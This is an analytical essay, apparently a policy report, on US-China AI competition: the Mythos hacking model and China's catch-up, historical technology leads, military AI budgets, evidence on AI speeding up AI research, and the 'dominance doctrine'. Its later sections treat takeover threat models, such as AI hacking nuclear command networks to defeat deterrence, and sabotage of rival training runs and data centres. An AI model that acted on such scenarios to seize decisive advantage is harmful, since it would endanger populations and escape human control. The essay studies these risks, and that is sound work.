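The most quoted Chinese demand for a rival to Mythos came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, who called for China to build an equivalent as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". He meant that the United States would hesitate to attack Chinese networks if China could do the same to American ones. His company sells security software and AI tools to Chinese businesses and government bodies, which would be likely buyers if Beijing agreed with him. His statement shows how one well-connected supplier wanted the government to see Mythos, but it doesn't show what the government had decided.

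Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in September 2026. It deserves more weight than Zhou's words because Chen is an official whose ministry catches foreign spies and runs many of China's own, including hackers, though he also has an interest in protecting its budget. Neither man's words prove that China has started a state project comparable to Stalin's crash programme to build the atomic bomb.

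China has also begun defensive programmes at home, which make sense whatever the United States intends. When Glasswing partners repair Linux, Windows or a common web browser, Chinese users benefit too, because the patches go to users everywhere. But Chinese ministries and state companies have been replacing foreign programs with domestic ones, which no Glasswing partner checks. If American agencies examine that software with Mythos and Chinese engineers don't do the same with a similar model, only the Americans will know where it is weak. A state can offset a rival's advantage by searching its own code, even with a somewhat weaker model, because that model can still find many of the same flaws.

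The main matching reply came from Moonshot, a private company, and did not resemble what Zhou had asked for. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to make misuse harder. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). A company trying to supply a deterrent would be unlikely to weaken its public model's hacking skills, although it could still train another version for the state.

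### How long the lead lasted

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Moonshot's score rose from about 33 percent with its previous model, Kimi K3, to 81 percent in fourteen weeks.

British and American government testers had scored K3 at a nearly identical 32.2 percent in July, when the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. If the two tests are the same or similar, K3.1 Pro had passed the American average of three months earlier, even after Moonshot had deliberately weakened it. One test cannot show whether K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws in real software, so the Chinese lag may be longer than the dates suggest. Anthropic had also been using Mythos for some weeks before April, which adds a month or two to the lag. A reasonable estimate of the American lead is seven or eight months, close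 to the average of seven months that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models.

The best American models improved during those months, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and then 5.1 by early October. China had roughly caught up with the American models of the spring, but not those of the autumn. That is enough for some purposes, because a flaw in a power company's software is just as dangerous whether the attacker finds it with the world's best model or the tenth best.

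Anthropic's lead over other American companies was even shorter. By late June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 to selected partners because of similar security concerns.

The US government lost control over access to this level of hacking skill on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

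Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start of perhaps six to twelve months. ENISA spent about three months of that time waiting and began its tests only weeks before K3.1 Pro came out. The order probably did little to slow Chinese developers, who had no access to Mythos and were improving their own models anyway.

### Is China already level in hacking?

The Dutch military intelligence service thinks China's offensive cyber capability is probably on a par with that of the United States. Its view deserves attention because the Netherlands is an American ally with no reason to flatter China, and because Chinese state hackers have targeted it. In early 2024 the service disclosed that they had broken into a research network of the Dutch defence ministry.

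Outsiders have to infer a country's hacking ability from the operations they catch. Chinese hackers have attacked Dutch networks and left traces the Dutch can study, but the Dutch see little of American operations against China. An intelligence service that sees more of one side's operations than the other's could overestimate or underestimate either side. Intelligence agencies also have some incentive to portray an opponent as dangerous, as the American air force did during the missile gap.

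The Dutch judgement is compatible with an American lead in models. A national hacking force needs people who know the target, places to launch attacks from, and long-held secret access to networks. China could equal the United States in all three while its best models trail by seven months. If the Dutch are right, the American lead in AI has not yet given the United States a clear military advantage in cyberspace. That could change if it makes much better use of its models. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA to use Mythos in operations against adversaries, but the results are secret.

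### Why a flaw loses its value

A secret software flaw becomes useless to an attacker once the software's owner patches it, and the owner may do so without knowing that anyone planned to use it. As defenders on all sides get better models, they will remove flaws that attackers have been saving.

Suppose a spy service knows three independent ways into a network, and defenders have a 60 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. If the defenders' chance of fixing each flaw rises to 90 percent, the spy service's chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. An attacker with several ways in will therefore probably keep at least one unless the defenders' search is very thorough. This helps to explain why Anthropic wanted partners to search whole systems, and why European banks wanted to run Mythos on their own code,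 which no outside partner would check for them.

Flaws that expire are a poor basis for the deterrence Zhou had in mind. A state can't reveal a particular flaw without losing it, which is the same conceal-or-reveal problem that made submarine tracking hard to exploit. It can let the rival know that it has a powerful model, but it must then keep finding new flaws as the old ones disappear. It may also be tempted to use a good flaw early, before somebody patches it.

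Anthropic found a partial way to prove what it knew without revealing it. For each flaw that nobody had yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic can then show that it was telling the truth in April. This method would not help a state make a threat, because the target would not get proof until the flaw no longer mattered.

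Phones usually install patches within days, but a water utility or a warship may run old software for years because its operators fear that a change will break something. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so systems that have not installed it become more exposed than before. With more than 10,000 serious flaws found by June and too few people to repair them, the state that patches its own systems faster may gain more than the state whose model finds the most flaws.

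## What the cases have in common, and whether the AI competition is an arms race

Comparing the eight cases shows which parts of the claim tend to hold and which tend to fail, though there are too few cases for statistics and they were not chosen at random.

| Case | Lead, and what people believed about it | What the leader sought and got | How rivals replied | What slowed or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
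| Atomic monopoly | Four years; Washington expected about eight | Sought Soviet concessions in Eastern Europe, got almost none | Soviet crash programme, first test in 1949 | Nothing; both sides went on to the hydrogen bomb |
| Sputnik and the missile gap | A few months in testing; Americans believed in a huge Soviet missile force | Sought a new status for Berlin, got talks and a tour of the United States | More than 1,000 American ICBMs by 1967 | Satellite photographs ended the belief but not the building |
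| Fifth Generation | None in AI; many in the West believed otherwise | Sought a stronger computer industry, got trained researchers | American, British and European programmes within three years | Poor results, few buyers and budget cuts |
| Precision weapons | Nearly two decades over China; Soviet officers overrated the early tests | Got Iraq and Serbia to give ground, mostly by bombing | Soviet and Serbian countermeasures; Chinese missiles and satellites | The Soviet collapse; nothing has stopped China |
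| Satellite navigation | 17 years over China in regional service | Got Europe to move a signal, in return for compatibility | Separate systems, complete after 12 to 26 years | A free signal kept most states from building their own |
| AI targeting | Very large over Iran, unknown over China | Sought broad Iranian concessions, got none that lasted | Iran frightened off tankers; China is buying similar tools | Nothing yet, though targets in Iran ran short |
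| Chip controls | Fivefold in computing power, about seven months in models | Sought delay, got some | Home-made chips, smuggling, free models, limits on rare earths | A truce that runs out on January 10, 2027 |
| Claude Mythos | Seven or eight months over China | Sought security; no ally made a clear concession | A Chinese company nearly caught up; Europe looked for substitutes | Moonshot published its model's weights |

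### What a lead brought

No leading state in the eight cases got a large concession from a rival by threat alone. Stalin kept control of Romania, Western troops stayed in Berlin, and the June 2026 terms with Iran included no nuclear deal. Precision weapons fit this pattern worst, because Iraq and Serbia did make concessions over Kuwait and Kosovo, though they did so after the threats had failed and they had been bombed for weeks.

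Small demands were more successful. Iraq pulled its divisions back from the Kuwaiti border in 1994, and Europe moved Galileo's encrypted signal in 2004. By a generous count, a lead brought some concession from another government in five of the eight cases. But the concession was only a postponed Bulgarian election for the atomic bomb and a foreign ministers' conference for Sputnik. In the chip case, China resumed magnet shipments it had cut off a few months earlier.

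Control of access worked better than threats of force, but China used it most successfully. Chinese limits on rare earths won a concession, leading the United States to suspend a new export rule within weeks. American control of chips has only gained time, and American control of Mythos won nothing clear from any ally. The results depended on how fast the harm came and whether the target could go elsewhere. A bank that is refused Mythos can try OpenAI, but a car factory has to stop production when it runs out of magnets.

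Leads also had more effect on friends than on enemies, as Nye and Owens predicted. The atomic monopoly made American leaders more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, and Maven has given Washington something to share with NATO and the Gulf states. Mythos fits this pattern worst, because Washington cut off its allies along with everyone else and gave them a reason to look for another supplier.

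### How rivals chose their reply

Rivals matched a lead more readily when it depended on one well-defined object, such as a bomb or a set of satellites, than when it depended on a whole industry, as the lead in precision weapons did. Rivals used cheap countermeasures where they existed, as Serbia did with decoys and Iran did with threats to shipping.

The Soviet bomb is hard to explain with any rule based on cost. The country was in ruins in 1945 and had a large army to rely on, yet Stalin chose to build the bomb as well as use the cheaper option of relying on the army. China's response after 1991 is hard to classify as either matching a rival's weapons or countering them, because China could threaten American carriers only by building much of what the Americans had.

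Beliefs about leads were badly wrong in at least four cases. Americans overrated Soviet missiles and Japanese computers, and Soviet officers overrated American precision weapons. In the atomic case, the United States instead overrated its own lead.

Exaggerating a rival's lead tended to speed up arming. Of the cases, Moonshot fits this pattern worst, because the company competes for customers and there is no evidence on record that fear of American military power led it to build a better model.

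### How long leads usually last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered wider evidence in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He listed the years in which states first acquired each of six military or space technologies. The gaps between the first state and the second are short.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
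| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Several separately aimed warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The average gap is two years and the median is one. Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies. The second gap depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, and would be three years if we counted only the full Soviet bomb of 1955.

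The list probably makes leads look shorter than they usually are. All six rows involve the same two countries, which were the strongest military powers of their day and were determined not to lose to each other. Other states took much longer. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. Most of the dates also mark a first success, which can come long before a country has a useful force.

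The gap was very different for stealth aircraft, which the United States had in service in 1983 and China in 2017, 34 years later. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are now too complex for a rival to copy quickly, even with stolen plans. China's slow progress with precision weapons supports their argument.

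The gap between American and Chinese AI models has so far been about seven months, similar to the gaps for the technologies in Bostrom's list. Much of the knowledge needed to build the models is public, and a company can copy a method without rebuilding a factory. An armed force's skill in using models is harder to copy, so if the United States has a long military lead in AI, that lead is more likely to come from this skill than from the models themselves.

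### The leads that nobody chased

Famous cases overstate how often a lead starts an arms race, because historians write more about leads that caused races than about leads that did not. If 100 technological leads arose in a century and 20 of them caused races, the true rate would be 20 percent. But if historians recorded all 20 of those leads and only 5 of the other 80, a reader would find races in 20 of the 25 recorded cases, or 80 percent.

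Cloud seeding is one such forgotten lead. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply roads. No one has shown that the Soviet Union tried to match it, and in 1977 both countries signed a treaty against hostile uses of weather modification. The seeding did not work well enough to frighten anybody. GPS, which is on the list of eight, is a similar case, since most countries kept using it.

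Selection distorts the evidence on leverage in the opposite direction, because a government that quietly gives way before anyone makes a demand leaves no crisis to study. Downes and Glaser made a similar argument about nuclear threats. Leads therefore probably cause races less often, and bring influence more often, than the historical record suggests. The failures in the table still count, because in those cases the leader made a demand and the rival refused.

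### Is the build-up military, and is it fast?

The AI competition would count as an arms race only if it were an unusually fast military build-up. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that it was not one. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, less than 1 percent of its budget. He saw AI as a general technology that armed forces were adopting, much as they had once adopted electricity. He was more worried that competition would lead states to field systems before they were safe.

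Five years later, the American figures look quite different. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect the services' sensors, commanders and weapons. It justifies part of the money with the words "to win the AI arms race". Most of the sum, $46.0 billion, would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centres, with commercial capacity rented when needed.

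That $46.0 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass separately from the regular budget. Whether Scharre's argument still holds depends largely on that vote.

| | With the extra package | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total military budget requested for 2027 | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Growth over 2026 | 44 percent | 9 percent |
| AI and joint command networks | $58.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
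| Share of the total | 4.0 percent | 1.1 percent |

By November 2026, the package was in doubt. President Trump called for it again on November 12, but it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported it (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026). A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen". He could imagine only a smaller bill to cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, but their priorities were missile defence, drones and munitions (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*).

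Requested funding is growing fastest for drones. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for a small office that tests autonomous systems, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Counting all autonomous and remotely operated systems as AI would raise AI's share of the full request to almost 8 percent, provided the budget categories don't overlap. But it would stretch the definition of AI, since a person steers many of these machines by radio. Much of the drone money also depends on the extra package.

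Even large increases leave American military spending far below Cold War levels as a share of national income. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators' regular budget would be the largest in American history after inflation, yet it comes to 3.22 percent of national income, substantially below the Cold War average.

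Spending has also lagged behind the orders. On June 5, 2026, Trump directed every national security agency to adopt AI faster. Less than three weeks later, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money but included no dedicated funds for the software those orders required. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explained that commands mostly buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the Iran war had drained. Lackey acknowledged that he works for a company that sells this software, but it is easy to check that the request has no budget line for it.

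Most of the money going into AI is private. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, by Segal's figures. The companies mostly build models to sell, but the Pentagon can use them too, as it did with Claude and Grok. Private investment therefore adds to American military power without being a military build-up, which makes military and commercial work much harder to tell apart than they were in 1945.

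The Chinese figures are far less complete. The Georgetown estimate for 2020, at least $1.6 billion, was just under 1 percent of China's announced military budget that year. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. The announced budget grew by 7.2 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is steady but not unusually fast. But it leaves out some military spending, and a shift towards AI within it would not change the total.

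### Do the two sides reply to each other?

Fast growth is an arms race only if each side is largely responding to the other. American officials certainly have China in mind. The Senate committee named it first among four adversaries whose threat the budget should address, and Pentagon planners wrote that deterring China would "provide leverage for the President to negotiate favorable terms". But the planners also described their aim as strength without confrontation, and the $11.7 billion they set aside for the programme meant specifically to deter China in the Pacific was less than 1 percent of the full request.

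Trump's proposed "AI Force" shows how hard it is to infer motives from announcements. On September 19, 2026, he said that he would create the force, which he compared to the Space Force. The name suggests a race, but ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reports that its tasks were unclear and that he linked it to watching for "bad" aspects of AI. A new branch of the armed forces would need an act of Congress.

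The Autonomous Warfare Command is further along. Hegseth announced it on September 30, and a memo of November 30 gave officials until January 7, 2027, to propose a commander and until October 1 to have the command ready for first operations. Its purpose is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its founders want to win the "cost exchange", meaning that a cheap drone should destroy something much more expensive. They learned the value of this at least as clearly from Ukraine and Iran as from China.

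China's military studied AlphaGo and the Gulf War, and it wants a system like Maven. This suggests that China is responding to the United States, though slowly and partly for domestic reasons, such as its officers' inexperience. The two governments are clearly in an economic and technological conflict in which each responds to the other within weeks. Since 2022, the clearest examples have been over export licences for chips and rare earths. There is little evidence that they respond to each other's military AI nearly as quickly.

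The evidence does not establish that the AI competition is an arms race by the strict definition, although the case for calling it one is stronger than when Scharre wrote. The competition will meet that definition if Congress approves the AI funding and new evidence shows Chinese military spending rising in response.

### Who says it is a race

Most declarations that AI is a race have come from American institutions. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration named its national AI plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race, although most of the plan's measures concerned looser regulation, data centres and exports. In September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

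In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is in this race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who concluded that the story that China is racing to achieve superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those who tell the story may believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation and government contracts, just as the air force gained from the missile gap.

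Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding doesn't rule out a race in military AI, because China could have no plan to reach superintelligence first and still want better targeting software than the United States has. Knowing who says there is a race also doesn't show whether there is one. For example, American air force officers had selfish reasons to predict a large Soviet missile force, but by 1972 the Soviet Union did have one.

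Rendall and colleagues also point out that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the atomic bomb, and that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government bent on winning would be unlikely to do. The second point is weaker than when they wrote in October 2026, because the Commerce Department restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres in November. The order against foreign users of Mythos had already shown how quickly controls can be imposed.

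The American chips left in Hong Kong are better evidence. A government determined to get superintelligence first, whatever the consequences, would probably have let its companies have them.

Some Chinese statements do point towards a race. The 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. Victor Gao, the think-tank vice-president who said China would never allow another country to dominate AI, also accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". According to ChinaTechNews, he suggested that China's control of rare earths could limit what the American military can do with its AI.

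None of these is a government order to race for superintelligence, and official statements have often called for cooperation instead. Three days after *Winning the Race* was published, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. States have reason to sound peaceful even when they are racing, and Stalin did not announce his bomb project. But a secret project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres and many chips, which are hard to hide from satellites and suppliers.

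### Does calling it a race help to make it one?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. As in the stag hunt described earlier, a promise to win would undermine the trust that restraint depends on. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

Talk of an AI race does affect domestic politics. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traced how American officials and companies use the race to argue against safety rules. OpenAI, for example, warned the government in its comments on the planned national strategy of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said that the United States might otherwise lose to China, but the argument does not always work, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes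 to 1. Abiri thinks the argument is a bad one because a country that gives up lasting safeguards for a short-lived lead soon loses the lead as well. The performance gap between top American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

The best-documented precedent is from 1983, when DARPA cited a threat from Japan to get funding. Its director did not believe in the threat, but he got the money, and it paid for a real programme. Talk of a race can therefore produce a build-up in one country whatever its rival does, although an arms race requires both to build up.

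The evidence for an effect on the rival is much weaker. Khrushchev's boasts and Japan's announcement provoked large replies, but those were claims about capability, and nobody has shown that the word "race" adds to the effect of such claims. China's 2017 plan drew on American policy papers from the year before, which dealt mainly with research, jobs and regulation, so China did not need an American declaration of a race to respond. A month after *Winning the Race*, China published targets for spreading AI through its economy by 2027 and 2030. These targets came from a policy already under way in 2024 and look nothing like a crash programme.

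The effects of what governments say are also hard to separate from the effects of what they do, since the governments that talk most about winning also restrict exports and buy weapons. The order of events suggests that actions matter more, because Xi, Zhou Hongyi and Gao were all responding to things Americans had done or built. Xi complained of Western containment in March 2023, five months after the first chip controls and well before the American commission asked for a new Manhattan Project. Zhou asked for a Chinese deterrent after Anthropic had built Mythos, and Gao complained about AI in American drones and missiles.

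## Whether far more capable AI would break the pattern

In the eight cases, the leading state gained little from its rivals before they matched its technology or found a way around it. Some writers expect far more capable AI to end this pattern by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". If AI can give a state that advantage, the history of bombs, missiles and satellites is a poor guide to the effects of a lead in AI.

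### The argument for dominance

Bostrom reasoned from the short gaps between leaders and followers in his list of six technologies. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one began. If the same change took ten years, several projects would go through it together, and none would be likely to dominate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, used this reasoning to advise the American government in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research, and thought that a lead of "mere months" could then decide who dominated. He cited the Gulf War as an example of what a lead of a few decades in military technology can do, and thought AI could produce that much progress in a few years.

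Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. It has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead grows into a large one.
2. The leader turns its better AI into weapons and intelligence faster than rivals can copy or counter them.
3. These weapons can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
4. The leader can use them, or credibly threaten to, before the rival stops it.

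The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should think the conclusion only about 13 percent likely. At 90 percent each, it is about 66 percent likely. Even a small chance of permanent rule by one state matters, so the argument deserves attention even from people who doubt it.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

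Recursive self-improvement means AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of a model's ability takes twelve months, and each doubling cuts the time for the next by a third. The doublings would take 12, 8, 5.3 months and so on, and ability would grow without limit within three years. If the problems get harder fast enough to cancel the extra help, every doubling still takes twelve months.

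AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

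The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex programming needed to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This unevenness limits the total gain. If AI took over 46 percent of the work on a project and did it instantly, the project would still finish only 1.85 times as fast, because people would have to do the rest. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures on coding and experiments.

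Google DeepMind was more sceptical in October. It had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October account deserves more weight because it was based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression in an interview.

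The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

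METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, though he called this a naive extrapolation (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It is naive because one doubling of the pace does not show that another will follow. AI is probably speeding up research at some companies, but nobody has yet shown that these gains produce further gains large enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

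Even much faster research would not necessarily make the lead last longer. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast while Chinese developers stay seven months behind, about as far as they were with Mythos. The American models would then be ahead by almost six years of progress at the old pace, but a follower on the same path would also speed up and would reach the leader's present level seven months later. To keep its advantage permanently, the leader would have to do something irreversible within those months.

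### Copying, factories and ordinary engineers

A rival that can steal a finished model's weights need not develop the model itself. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks leading American laboratories are not on course to protect their models from a determined state. Without that protection, China could wipe out most of the American research lead overnight (Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

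Stealing an American model would not give China more chips, so the United States could still run far more copies of it. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, compared with the five to one that Segal's figures implied for May 2025. More computing power also speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. By Parrack's estimate, a laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

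A state needs more than better models to build better armed forces. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a state with a superb model still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units to get AI-guided drones into a war. Each step takes time, which a rival can use to respond. China took nearly two decades to answer the American precision weapons of 1991, mostly because it had to build systems and learn to use them together.

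Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligent AI would also run the factories. Robots would build more robots, and production would speed up dramatically along with research. This could happen eventually, but existing factories have to build the first robots, and China manufactures far more than the United States does. Hacking is the quickest way around this limit because software doesn't have to be manufactured. If AI brings a sudden military advantage, it will probably show up in hacking before drones.

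Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a broader objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general technology makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, and had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to do so. A century later Japan led in some electronics industries but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computers through its economy.

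By this reasoning, the country that gains most from AI will be the one whose hospitals, factories and army units learn to use it well, even if its best model is a few months behind. Ding's cases took decades, partly because people had to learn new skills. An AI that supplies those skills might spread much faster. But a factory would still have to give the AI access to its data, and a general would still have to trust it. Obstacles can also be as ordinary as the Pentagon's shortage of secure computing. Ding's evidence concerns economic strength over a generation, so it does not rule out a sudden military advantage, but it does make a gradual, visible one more likely.

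### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

Russia and China can both destroy American cities, and a state cannot dominate rivals that can do this to it. People who think AI could give a state a decisive advantage believe it could remove this danger. It might find every submarine and mobile missile launcher at once, or hack the networks that carry launch orders. Aschenbrenner also imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly says that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

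James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, disputed this in a 2025 RAND essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He also noted that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. The defender has the easier task because only a few of its weapons need to survive. The Soviet reply to Reagan's missile defence also suggests that countermeasures can be much cheaper than the system they defeat.

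An attack meant to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear missiles and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two survive, and the chance that none does is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. No government could test such an attack in advance, so its leaders would have to trust a calculation, probably one made by the same AI that enabled the attack.

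In that example, each missile has to be stopped separately. A hack that disabled the whole command system would stop all 200 together, which is why cyberattack is the most worrying of the proposed methods. States can reduce the danger by having several independent ways to send orders, or by letting submarine crews fire on their own if their capital is destroyed. Both measures have drawbacks, because a force that can fire without new orders is more likely to fire by mistake.

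Fearon also asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit a superintelligence with powers traditionally ascribed to gods. People trying to work out what it could do to a nuclear deterrent might then be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI would defeat deterrence. For AI that people can describe today, Fearon has the better argument.

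### What the losing side would do

A rival that believed it was about to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. Governments usually consider a preventive attack only when they expect a large loss of power, think force can prevent it, and believe they can bear the consequences.

Suppose a government puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the expected harm from an attack, including the danger of nuclear war, at 30. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, it reduces the total expected harm only if the government thinks domination is more than 60 percent likely without an attack. With a 90 percent chance of success, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If the chance of success is 30 percent or lower, attacking never reduces the total expected harm.

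This helps explain why preventive war over AI seems unlikely for now. Few governments are nearly that confident that AI would bring domination, and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025), Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project, even though the threat was clear and the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

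Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. The dispute over Taiwan and its chip factories adds to it. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid this by offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. The Baruch Plan failed in similar circumstances, when the Soviet Union would not accept controls that left it behind. The promise would also be hard to believe, because the United States would be strong enough to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit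 not to use AI to dominate others. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to turn the rival's incentive to act early into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their scheme, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects that others would sabotage its project.

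The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference, such as a hack that spoils a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers or the power stations that supply them, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to agree on these steps in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

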